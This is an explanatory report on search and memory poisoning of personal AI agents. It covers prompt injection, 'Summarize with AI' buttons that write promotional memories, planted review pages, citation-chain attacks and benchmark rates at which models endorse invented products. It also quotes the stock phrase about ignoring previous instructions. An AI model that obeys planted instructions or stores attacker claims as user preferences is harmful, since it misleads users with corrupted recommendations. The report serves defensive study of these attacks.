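# Search Poisoning and Memory Poisoning in Personal AI Agents: How Recommendations Are Corrupted and How Their Sources Can Be Traced

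## How a personal agent searches, remembers and recommends

A personal AI agent is an assistant that searches, remembers and acts for one user across many sessions. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it. Ordinary software sends the model's queries to a search engine, keeps notes about the user and operates other services, such as a calendar or a shop. *Personal LLM Agents* (2024), an early survey, defined these agents by their deep integration with personal data, devices and services. Because of that integration, two people who ask the same model the same question can get different answers.

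Many of the questions people ask a personal agent are requests for advice, such as which phone to buy, which dentist to see or which flight to book. The agent bases its advice on the pages a search returned and the notes left over from earlier sessions. The user rarely looks at these texts, and an outsider can tamper with either. Search poisoning means publishing or altering web content so that an agent's search returns it and the agent's answer changes. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false or attacker-chosen content that affects later sessions.

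A user about to spend two weeks hiking in Norway asks her agent which travel insurance to buy. The agent recommends Corvane, a fictional insurer whose policy excludes mountain rescue. This could have happened in two ways.

In the first case, the search results are planted. Over the previous month, someone working for Corvane published a comparison guide, a few forum posts and a page made to look like a consumer test, all ranking Corvane first. The agent's search returns these pages, and the agent recommends Corvane based on them.

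In the second case, the search results have not been manipulated, but the agent's notes about the user include the line "prefers Corvane for travel insurance". She never said this. The agent added the line three weeks earlier, when she asked it to summarise an article about packing that contained text designed to make the agent store that line. The agent now treats it as her preference and moves Corvane to the top of an otherwise fair list.

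The two answers look much alike to her, but the planted pages reach anyone who asks a similar question, and anyone who looks for them can find them. The planted memory affects only her and can't be found by searching the web. It can come back whenever she asks about insurance, until somebody deletes it.

### From question to answer

The agent first turns her question into a search query, perhaps "travel insurance Norway hiking". The search service returns a ranked list. Each item has an address, a title and usually a snippet, which is a sentence or two that stands in for the page. The list doesn't include the full text, so the agent has to fetch the page in a second call to read it.

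*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test environment that separates searching from reading pages. One command returns only titles, addresses and timestamps, and another returns the text of a chosen page. In each round, the agent can search again, open a page or answer. If it hasn't answered after ten rounds, it has to answer with the information it has.

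An agent that answers from the search results alone has read only the snippets, and a snippet can misrepresent its page. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) includes an attack in which the snippet ranks a health product first, but the page is a neutral article that never mentions the product. An agent that opens the page could notice the mismatch.

Every agent has short-term memory, which is the current conversation and is lost when that conversation ends. Persistent memory is stored text about the user or past tasks that the agent can load in later sessions. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that persistent memory lets an agent keep adapting to its user but is more prone to overload and stale content. Microsoft describes current assistants as storing preferences such as a favoured format, details of past projects and contacts, and standing rules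 the user has set.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as the Corvane line. Experience memory records what the agent did before and how it turned out, so a false record of a Corvane claim that paid out promptly would belong there. Procedural memory holds reusable steps, such as "when booking a trip, add Corvane cover". The paper rates procedures as the higher-impact target because they directly govern what the agent does, while facts only inform its reasoning.

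An agent typically loads only some of its stored notes for each question. Many systems convert each note and the new question into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then loads the notes whose numbers are closest to the question's. A note about travel insurance will therefore go unused through months of recipes and emails, then be loaded when the user asks a related question. In some systems, the model retrieves notes by making a tool call, a request that the surrounding software carries out. In others, the software adds notes to the model's input without a tool call, which is known as implicit retrieval.

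The model composes its answer from its context, which is all the text it reads before writing. The context now holds the user's question and notes, the search results, perhaps a few full pages, and the developer's instructions. Dash and colleagues point to two weaknesses here. The model receives everything as one sequence, with no structural line between instructions and data. Once text from several sources is mixed in the context, the model also cannot reliably identify which source each part came from.

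### Writing a memory and using it

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the life of a memory with two equations. The first covers the session in which the agent stores something:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

M is the set of memories the agent holds at the start. U is the user's input, a pair (q, d) where q is the request and d is any document or page that comes with it. The memory writer W takes the input and the existing memories and returns any new entries it selects for storage, possibly none. The sign ∪ joins two sets, so M′ contains the old memories and the new ones.

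The second equation covers a later session:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

Here U′ is the new input. R is the retrieval mechanism, which picks the entries in M′ that seem relevant to U′. G is the language model, which generates the response y.

In the insurance example, q was "summarise this article", d was the article on packing, and W returned one entry, the Corvane line. Three weeks later U′ is the question about Norway, R selects the line because it concerns travel insurance, and G writes a recommendation with the line in view. With planted search results the fault lies on the other side. M′ may be spotless, and the poison comes in with U′, if one counts the pages that the agent fetched as part of the material accompanying the question. (Pulipaka and colleagues define d as context that the user links or attaches, so this stretches their notation a little.)

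Memory is vulnerable because W takes d as input as well as q. If W used only the user's own words, an article could not add anything to memory, but the agent also could not remember the dates in a flight confirmation she forwarded, which is the sort of thing people want it to remember. The first equation also doesn't record where an entry came from, so M′ does not distinguish a preference she typed herself from one that came from a stranger's article.

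What serves as W varies by product. In one design, the model itself uses a tool to issue an explicit command to save a piece of text while handling the request. Pulipaka and colleagues put ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in this group. In the other design, a separate manager program, such as Mem0, reads the exchange and selects what to keep, and the model that talks to the user never issues a save command.

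A model with a memory tool can decline to save something suspicious, and its save command is a distinct step that a developer can log or block. With a memory manager, the assistant may handle a suspicious article sensibly and the Corvane line may still end up in memory, because the manager decides separately what to save from the same exchange. Pulipaka and colleagues add that such managers work asynchronously, after the harmful text has already entered the system, so a check during the conversation comes too early to stop it from being saved.

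Dash and colleagues instead classify memory writes by what triggers them. The first trigger is an explicit instruction to remember something, and the other three can occur without anyone giving one. The second is a standing policy in the developer's instructions, which tends to be vague, such as saving whatever seems important. The third is compaction. When a conversation ends or grows too long for the context, the software has the model condense it into notes, which can include text from web pages as well as the user's own remarks. The fourth is the agent turning a completed task into a reusable procedure.

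### Instructions and false evidence

An attacker who controls a web page can use it for prompt injection or evidence manipulation. Prompt injection is text in outside content that a model obeys as if it were an instruction from its user, such as a hidden line on a comparison site telling AI assistants to rank Corvane first. Evidence manipulation means planting false facts or false signs of credibility, with no instruction to the model. In the fake consumer test, for example, the result is false, but a human reader would find nothing odd.

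False evidence can corrupt a recommendation even without instructions to the agent. Bi and colleagues describe a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 whose makers invented a fitness tracker, the "Apollo-9", and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it across the web. Several chatbots then listed the nonexistent device among their top choices. The poisoned pages in Bi and colleagues' own experiments also contain no instructions.

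Commands aimed at the agent and false reviews call for different defences. A filter can look for commands because they have a recognisable form. A false review looks like a real one, so the agent has to check who wrote it and whether sources that agree all trace back to one source, much as a careful shopper would. Dash and colleagues describe the same problem with memory. Existing prompt-injection defences miss poisoned text that reads as ordinary, relevant information, and an agent with a vague policy of saving relevant information will save it.

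An attacker's instruction or false claim can corrupt a single answer, or it can be stored in memory and corrupt later ones. Memory poisoning needs only one successful write, as Dash and colleagues stress, whereas an attack that affects only the current answer needs the harmful text to be in the context every time.

In Pulipaka and colleagues' scheme, a memory poisoning attack succeeds only if the system stores the false entry, retrieves it in a later session, and then acts on it. For example, a poisoned note about travel insurance does no harm to a user who never travels.

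### Measuring an attack and tracing its source

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack achieves its stated goal. Studies differ in the goal they set and in which cases they include in the denominator, so it is risky to compare their percentages without checking both.

In studies of search, the attacker's goal is typically endorsement, meaning that the agent presents the attacker's claim to the user as its own recommendation. Mentioning Corvane or warning against it is not endorsement, but weak recommendations can be. Bi and colleagues count a phrase as weak as "worth considering". The judge in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* also counts hedged recommendations, so an answer that treats the planted product as legitimate still counts if it advises the user to consult a professional. In studies of memory, the goal may be only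 to get text into the agent's memory. Dash and colleagues call an attack successful when the memory store ends up containing the attacker's target text or a paraphrase of it, whether or not the agent then makes a bad recommendation.

The endorsement rate depends on which runs are counted. Suppose researchers run the insurance question 100 times, a planted page turns up in 40 of the runs, and the agent endorses Corvane in 20 of those 40. The rate over all runs is 20%. Bi and colleagues count only the runs in which the agent saw the fake brand, which gives a rate of 50%. The first figure is closer to what a user would experience, at least if the test's search engine behaves like a real one. The second measures how easily the agent is misled once it has seen the fake brand.

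The hiker in Norway wants to know where one recommendation came from, which a success rate over a batch of tests can't show. She can find out only if somebody kept records. Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from, who wrote it and how it reached the agent. For the Corvane line, it would include the address of the packing article, the date, and that the words came from the article, not from her. When an agent builds one memory out of others, the part of provenance that records the earlier entries is called lineage. An evidence trail is the wider set of stored records that link a recommendation to the pages, memories and steps behind it.

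Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where stored entries came from. Microsoft advises users who distrust a recommendation to ask the assistant for its reasons and references. This may help, particularly when the references are weak. But if models are as poor at attributing text to its source as Dash and colleagues hold, the assistant's explanation, which is also generated text, can be wrong about what led to the recommendation.

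### Earlier attacks

Search engine poisoning, which is much older than language models, uses planted links and similar tricks to push a page up the rankings. Microsoft compares promotional links that are now meant to write to assistants' memories to this practice. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker, without talking to the model, leaves instructions in a web page or email that the model will later read. PoisonedRAG, which Wei Zou and colleagues first circulated in 2024, targeted retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that software retrieves from a collection. A few planted documents could produce the attacker's chosen answer to a chosen question. AgentPoison, from the same year, extended this to agents' memories and knowledge bases, but the attacker needed direct access to the memory. MINJA removed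 that requirement in 2025. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), its attacker only had to send the agent queries. In 2026 Pulipaka and Dash and their colleagues study attackers who cannot send the agent queries, but who control a page or document and wait for somebody's agent to read it.

### How OWASP and MITRE classify the threat

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes rankings of software risks, released a list for AI agents on 9 December 2025, which security teams use as a reference. Its sixth entry, ASI06, is "Memory & Context Poisoning". In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) describe this poisoning as reshaping an agent's behaviour long after the initial interaction. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the entry argues that persistence is more central to the category than the fact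 that a model once read something malicious.

Cisco researchers found a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer copied a software project and approved the routine installation of its missing components, and hostile text from the project ended up in the agent's persistent memory. The software loaded that memory into the system prompt, the developer-level instructions that a model gives special weight, so the text kept influencing the agent's behaviour in other projects and even after a restart. Anthropic responded by taking user memories out of the system prompt, which closed the high-trust route that Cisco had reported. The case shows that where software puts a memory affects how much harm the memory can do.

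The American non-profit MITRE maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It lists "AI Agent Context Poisoning" as technique AML.T0080, in an entry dating from September 2025. The technique's two branches are "Memory", which covers changes that persist across chat sessions, and "Thread", which covers malicious instructions that last for the rest of one conversation. It is therefore somewhat wider than memory poisoning, although Microsoft at one point calls it "Memory Poisoning". MITRE grades it "Demonstrated", the middle of three grades, above "Feasible" and below "Realized".

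The Corvane memory fits both ASI06 and the Memory branch of AML.T0080. The planted search results are harder to classify. The ATLAS entry for agents that fetch hostile web pages, AML.T0078, concerns pages that carry prompt injections or malicious code, and the fake consumer test contains neither. The closest match is probably MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* entry, AML.T0070. Its definition explicitly includes false or misleading information, although it covers content that a retrieval system has indexed rather than the open web.

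## Real attempts to influence what assistants remember and recommend

Corvane is fictional, but real companies have tried to get themselves into assistants' memories. Many used a button on their websites, usually labelled "Summarize with AI". Microsoft security researchers described the practice in February 2026 and named it AI recommendation poisoning.

### How the button works

The button is a link to an AI assistant. Most large assistants accept a question as part of the web address, so the link can open the assistant with that question already in the input box. This can be harmless, as when a hiking blog saves readers from pasting an article into ChatGPT and asking for a summary.

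In the cases Microsoft collected, the pre-filled text asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company in future conversations as a trusted source, or as the place to go for some topic. The reader sees only the button's label unless she hovers over it and reads a long address. Microsoft demonstrated the effect with a made-up website. After a user clicked its button, the assistant's saved memories included the site as a trusted source.

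If the hiker had clicked such a button on Corvane's blog, her assistant might now hold a note that Corvane is an authority on travel insurance. Even without an instruction to recommend Corvane's policy, the note could lead the model to give extra weight to Corvane's own comparison guide when a search returns it. Microsoft adds that the trust may extend to everything on the site, including strangers' comments.

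In Pulipaka and colleagues' notation, the packing article's hidden text was in d, whereas a button puts its text in q, the request. A rule that only the user's own words can change memory would therefore not stop text from a button. Reflectiz, which sells website monitoring, similarly points out in its follow-up, *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, that screening retrieved web pages does not catch prompts that arrive through a click.

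### What Microsoft counted

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts written to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. (The report's summary gives "over 50" prompts and 14 industries.) Some accounts have misreported these numbers. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), puts the number of companies at over 50 instead of 31.

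All of them were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the prompts that Microsoft reproduces instruct the assistant to treat the company as a trusted or authoritative source. The most aggressive were written to store a whole paragraph of advertising copy, including product features and selling points.

It's hard to tell from these figures how common the practice is. Microsoft doesn't report how many links it reviewed, so we can't calculate a rate from the 50 prompts. The sample also leaves out buttons whose links nobody emailed, so 31 companies is a minimum. Microsoft notes that every prompt contained a phrase such as "remember" or "in future conversations", but this was nearly guaranteed because the researchers were collecting attempts to influence memory.

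The larger gap is that Microsoft counted links but gives no figures for clicks, memories written or recommendations changed. Somebody has to click a link before the assistant can save anything or act on it later. The report's story about a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. Figures for how often assistants write memories have to come from controlled tests such as those by Pulipaka and colleagues.

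Microsoft also says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot, its own assistant. The new protections may have worked, or some of the prompts may never have worked reliably. Microsoft doesn't list the cases, so an outsider can't tell. The report is good evidence that ordinary companies are trying this, but weak evidence about how much they have achieved.

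### A marketing idea and its defenders

The companies could copy a technique that the marketer Yesilyurt (2025) had published that June, in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, as a remedy for falling traffic from Google. Yesilyurt called the method CiteMET, for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable", and supplied link templates for five AI services, a free link generator and a plugin for the website software WordPress. Yesilyurt suggested that online shops run the buttons before Black Friday, so that assistants would already remember the brand when shoppers started asking what to buy. Microsoft traced the trend it saw to public tools like these, including a free code package named after CiteMET, and concluded that the technique now takes no more effort than installing a plugin.

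It is unclear whether the buttons help the sites that use them. Yesilyurt shows screenshots of traffic from AI services, without a comparison, and concedes that few readers may click. Casey Markee, a consultant to food bloggers, gives better numbers in Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, which defends the practice. A large recipe site added AI buttons and short article summaries in June 2025, and its visits from ChatGPT rose from 232 one winter to 1,835 the next. The buttons may have contributed little to that rise, since the site added the summaries at the same time and more people may have been using ChatGPT. Readers clicked the button for ingredient substitutions 5,416 times and the one for a summary 745 times. Markee sees no evidence that the buttons lead assistants to cite a site more often at scale.

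Markee thinks the talk of poisoning is overblown. He considers hidden instructions deceptive, but says a visible prompt that the reader can edit or ignore is more like a bookmark. He is right that such a prompt affects only the reader's own assistant. But the prompt he gives as a good example asks the assistant to associate a recipe site with expertise in certain dishes for future reference, and Microsoft's list of poisoning attempts includes nearly identical requests.

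So the disagreement is about whether the reader knows what she is sending. Markee assumes that she can read the prompt before it runs, but Reflectiz describes links that run it without confirmation. Some assistants now fill in the text and wait for the user to send it, but even then, someone who has clicked a button for a summary has little reason to read the request closely. Before Microsoft's report appeared, Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for search marketers, objected that nothing in the link told users it would try to write to their ChatGPT memory.

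Reflectiz found two more examples on live websites. A company that sells consent-management software used its summary buttons to ask assistants to tag its articles as a source of expertise. A security vendor put "ask AI" buttons on the pages comparing it with its competitors. It used the prompt behind the Grok button to tell the assistant to base its summary solely on the vendor's own blog post and to save the vendor's domain as a trusted source. A customer looking for a second opinion would get a skewed answer immediately and perhaps more later. Reflectiz writes that the effect lasts indefinitely, but it doesn't report how often any assistant saved the note.

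### Searching for the links

Microsoft published search queries that let a company's security team look for these links in its own records. The email query selects links whose domain contains the name of a major assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot. It then extracts the pre-filled text and flags it if it contains any of seven words: remember, memory, trusted, authoritative, future, citation or cite. A second query does the same for messages in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, and a third looks for users who clicked the links.

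This takes little computing power and would catch the prompts that Microsoft quotes, but it depends on a list of just seven words. The consent company's prompt, as Reflectiz records it, contains only one of them, "future", so the same request without that word would go undetected. The list also produces false alarms. For example, it matches a link with a prompt to summarize an article about the future of farming.

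The query can also miss the link itself. Two of Yesilyurt's five templates open AI services through google.com and x.com, and neither domain is on Microsoft's list. Yesilyurt also recommends link shorteners for tracking clicks, and a shortened link hides both the assistant's address and the prompt until someone clicks it. Buttons that people click while browsing don't show up in email or chat records, so Microsoft suggests applying the same logic to browser histories and web traffic logs.

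No version of this search would help against planted pages. The hiker opened the packing article and asked for the summary herself, so there was no pre-filled link to find. The fake consumer test that ranks Corvane first doesn't involve a link to an assistant either.

Microsoft also advises users to look through their saved memories and delete any they don't remember creating. This works however a false entry got there, but the user has to recognise it as false, and an entry like "Prefers Corvane for travel insurance" is easy to miss in a list of real preferences.

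### Planted instructions on the live web

On the search side, the best count covers prompt injection. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. The sample held 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Many matches came from articles about prompt injection, so reviewers sorted them, partly by hand. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. They appeared on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million searched.

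The researchers then added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. Most had nothing to do with recommendations. Many tried to make AI crawlers produce garbage, and others told them not to reuse the site's content or tried to expose bots posing as people. About a tenth, 1,521 injections on 139 hosts, tried to influence what a model would say about a product, a person or a source. A single injection can count in several rows of this table:

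| What the planted text asks for | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote content or a product | 1,040 | 1,006 | 35 |
| Cite the page as a source | 542 | 541 | 2 |
| Give a positive review | 502 | 431 | 85 |
| Insert links to a website | 346 | 184 | 10 |
| Favour a job candidate | 48 | 40 | 23 |

Nearly all the demands for citation came from one host that had put the same text on 540 pages. The number of hosts is therefore a better guide than the number of pages to how many people are trying this, and it is small. However, the injected text tends to stay. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had copied a year earlier, Khodayari and colleagues found that 66% already contained an injection.

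Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. Only eight pages in a million contain them, but an agent reads the pages that rank well for its query, so a few planted pages on a narrow topic, such as Norwegian travel insurance, could matter a great deal to the few people who ask about it.

Khodayari and colleagues stress that the count is also a minimum. Their method can miss injections in other languages, in unfamiliar wording or in images, and a website could show its injection only to AI agents and serve a clean page to the archive. The study cannot detect evidence manipulation, because a false review matches none of the 3,963 phrases.

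Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether 100 of the injections work, leaving each on its original page. They gave the pages to 13 models in four formats and asked for summaries, for 5,200 runs in all. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when the page was plain text and 1.1% when it kept its HTML, the code that structures a web page. This is probably because the code shows that the text was hidden from human readers, and removing the code makes the instruction look like part of the article. Small models followed the instruction most often, in 8% of plain-text runs, while commercial models with undisclosed designs followed it in 0.6% of runs across all formats. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

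These figures are weak evidence of how often an agent would recommend a planted product. The task was to summarise, most of the injections in the collection weren't promotional, and the experiment didn't track what the models did afterwards. Measuring how often agents recommend planted products requires tests built around recommendations.

Google ran a similar scan of Common Crawl and reported on it in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the results, and had people check them. The scan found businesses that instructed AI assistants to promote them, in one case with an elaborate prompt that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Google rated most of what it found as unsophisticated. It also reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but its "malicious" category covers data theft and destructive commands.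 Google puts promotional injections in a separate category and gives no trend for them.

### Public assistants that repeated planted pages

Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, published a page on his personal website about the tech journalists who are best at eating hot dogs, naming himself a champion. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim by the next day. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* says the work took about 20 minutes.

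Gizmodo also noted that almost nobody searches for that topic, so a single page could easily dominate it. Travel insurance is a much more crowded subject, and one page on a personal website would probably go unnoticed. The invented Apollo-9 fitness tracker is a closer parallel to Corvane because it competed with real products, but it took a campaign of planted pages. Both stunts show that public assistants have presented planted claims to users as fact or advice, though neither shows how often this happens.

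Companies do the same thing for profit. PPC Land, a trade publication for online advertisers, reported that by May 2025 search specialists had noticed Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, citing articles in which a company ranked itself the best in its field. Such an article may contain no false statements of fact, which makes it hard to distinguish marketing from search poisoning.

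### How search and assistant companies have responded

PPC Land reports that Google amended its spam policies on 15 May 2026 to name its AI answers. Google's definition of spam now includes attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Pages that break the rules can lose their place in search results. According to eWeek, Google says the new wording only clarifies what it already enforced.

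The policy applies to Google Search, so it doesn't cover a note in somebody's ChatGPT memory. It's also hard to apply to pages with many authors. Search Engine Journal cites Cornell Tech research on the community pages that AI research agents rely on, where a stranger's comment can plant a recommendation that the page's author never made. Removing the page from search results would penalize the forum for one person's comment, and agents would lose the honest answers on the page. The obvious defences that the Cornell researchers examined all had drawbacks.

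Microsoft says that Copilot filters out known injection patterns, keeps the user's instructions separate from outside content, and lets users view and delete memories. The separation should help against the packing article, but much less against a button, whose text arrives as the user's own instruction. To protect against buttons, an assistant could leave pre-filled text for the user to send, or ask the user before saving anything from a link.

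Nobody presents these measures as a complete fix. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says this isn't a problem that can be solved once and left behind. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered an analysis by the security company Forcepoint of memory poisoning through hidden web text. Forcepoint's analysis is a threat model, so it describes how such an attack would work but doesn't count how often it has happened.

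## Planted web pages and the recommendations of thirteen models

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, published by Yimeng Chen and colleagues in June 2026, measures how often agents recommend planted products. To avoid publishing fake pages, the researchers inserted them into stored copies of real search results, then gave those results to 13 models. They named the test SearchGEO, after generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing web content so that AI-generated answers will include it.

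### How the test works

The test has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each asks for a recommendation, such as a supplement for type 2 diabetes or a password manager. For each question, Chen and colleagues invented a product or service for the attacker to promote. They also wrote a reference answer and checked it against authoritative sources, such as American Diabetes Association guidelines.

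Each model answered every question seven times, once with clean search results and once under each of six attack conditions, for a total of 308 cases per model, 264 of them attacks. The success rates exclude the clean runs, which serve as a baseline. After the researchers corrected one mistake by the judge, none of the 572 clean runs across the thirteen models was counted as recommending the invented product.

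The agent's first search always returns up to ten stored Google results for the question, with planted items in the first position or the first three. A later search with similar wording can return the planted items again, but a search on a different subject returns live Google results, which contain no planted items.

GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the fake pages to imitate the real results. The researchers then edited them by hand, for instance to rename invented brands that turned out to exist. The background facts on the pages are meant to be true, and only the claim about the product is false.

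GPT-5.4-mini, one of the 13 models tested, also judged whether each answer endorsed the product. As a check, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's answers, and the two judges agreed every time. Opus also rewrote a sample of the fake pages, which changed at most one result in 308. These checks are weaker than they sound because both used GPT-5.4-mini's answers, and that model endorsed the attacker's product in only two of its 264 attack cases, leaving very little room for disagreement. The researchers report no such check for the models that often endorsed the products.

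### Five ways to plant a claim

Hidden text sits in parts of a page's code that a browser doesn't display, so a human visitor sees only a neutral article. When the hidden text instructed the agent to recommend the product, the attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average across the 13 models. When it instead stated a false fact, such as the result of an invented study, the average was 2.4%. Gemini 3 Flash accounts for much of the difference, endorsing the product in 2.3% of cases with hidden instructions and 18.2% with hidden false facts.

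A snippet that ranks the product first, attached to a page that never mentions it, succeeded in 1.2% of cases.

Forged authority uses a single page that looks like an institution's work, such as a review in an invented medical journal by invented experts. The fake consumer test that ranks Corvane first is another example. The average for this method is 14.2%.

To create false agreement, the attacker plants three pages of different types, perhaps an institute's report, a news article and a forum discussion, that recommend the same product without mentioning one another. This worked in 24.8% of cases. A citation chain also uses three pages, but a review cites the authoritative-looking page and a forum post cites both. Citation chains worked most often, in 37.2% of cases. Corvane already has the pages for a citation chain, and would only need its comparison guide to cite the fake test and its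 forum posts to link to both.

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern by the fact that safety training mostly teaches models to refuse planted orders, and false evidence contains none.

The success rate of citation chains also varied by subject. It was 65.7% for questions on consumer technology, 42.0% on law, 23.1% on health and 18.2% on finance. None of the questions were about travel insurance. It is a financial product, but people shop for it by brand, as they do for antivirus software, so it's hard to say which rate better applies to the hiker's case.

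### Which models endorsed the fakes

The table gives the percentage of attack cases in which each model endorsed the invented product. The first column of figures covers all six attack conditions.

| Model | All attacks | Forged authority | False agreement | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 22.7 |
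| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 29.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 31.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4 | 13.6 | 29.5 | 40.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4 | 25.0 | 29.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8 | 25.0 | 45.5 | 75.0 |
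| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 27.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 |

Each figure for a single attack is based on 44 questions, so one answer changes it by 2.3 percentage points. The models differ by far more than that.

The top models seem to have earned their places in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the other results. GPT-5.4-mini searched little, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it relied on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched almost five times per question, though more searching doesn't by itself make an agent safe.

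This table alone is a weak basis for choosing an agent, because *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) reports nearly the reverse order for two of the same models. In its FORGE test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a fake product in 49.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 13.3%.

The most likely reason is the way they made the fakes. SearchGEO's planted pages are new texts written to promote a product. Luo and Chen took real pages and replaced the name of the leading brand with an invented one, leaving everything else alone. With the top three of ten results altered in this way, the model read ordinary reviews that happened to praise a brand that doesn't exist. When the researchers instead had whole fake reviews written, 11 of their 12 models recommended the fakes more often. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended them less often. That fits a model that is good at spotting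 promotional writing and has no particular defence against a false name in honest-looking text. (Most of FORGE is in Chinese, and its models answered without searching further, so other differences may have contributed.)

FORGE also found a difference between product categories that bears on Corvane. Models recommended fake restaurants and other dining options in 81.7% of cases on average, but fake phones and computers in 22.8%. Luo and Chen found that models recommend fakes less often in categories where their knowledge of the real brands is reliable. An agent's training data probably mentioned the big phone makers many times, but it may have included far less about which insurers cover mountain rescue in Norway.

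Newer models have since overtaken the 13 in the table, but some still endorse fake brands. In the September 2026 tests by Bi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed a fake brand in 51.6% of the runs where it saw one backed by apparently corroborating evidence, and GPT-5.6-sol did so in 46.8%.

### When several sources agree

False agreement and citation chains succeeded more often than forged authority, but they also put three fake pages in the results instead of one, so the difference could be due to the extra planted text. Chen and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Flash. The model endorsed the product in 39% of cases when the results included one page from a false-agreement set, 55% with two pages, and 77% with all three. Citation chains followed the same pattern. Repeating a single forged-authority page two or three times made little difference.

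Suppose the hiker's agent runs on this model and behaves the same way for insurance. If Corvane gets only its comparison guide into the results, the agent recommends Corvane about two times in five. Adding a forum thread and the fake consumer test roughly doubles that rate. All three texts came from one person working for Corvane, so they give the hiker no more evidence than one would, but they look like three separate sources to the model.

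The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of agreement perfectly. The page that the researchers repeated wasn't in the false-agreement sets, and each page they added to a set also introduced a new type of source. Showing the same forum thread three times would have been a closer comparison. The main test gave 72.7% for what appears to be the same three-page set-up, so the results vary somewhat from run to run.

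Other experiments support the view that more planted pages do more damage. In FORGE, the most vulnerable models recommended the fake more than half the time once three of the ten results were altered. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studied false claims in general. Models answering from ten search results accepted the claim 88.1% of the time with just one fabricated document, which left less room for an increase, and at least 98.0% of the time with five or more.

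The strongest evidence on the other side is in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026). Boots gave an agent three reports that all rested on the same unsupported claim. The agent marked the claim as verified almost as often when one publisher had issued all three reports (45 of 60 cases) as when several had (47 of 60). But Boots used only one small model, Qwen3-4B, and in half of the tasks it already accepted the claim every time with one publisher, so adding publishers could not raise the rate. Boots therefore does not conclude that agents resist this kind of pressure.

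The effect of position in the search results is less clear. In SearchGEO, moving all three planted pages from the top of the list to the middle or the bottom made no significant difference. In FORGE, a single altered page misled models far more often in first place than in any other position, where the rate was 1–4%. Perhaps position matters for a single page but not for a group, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

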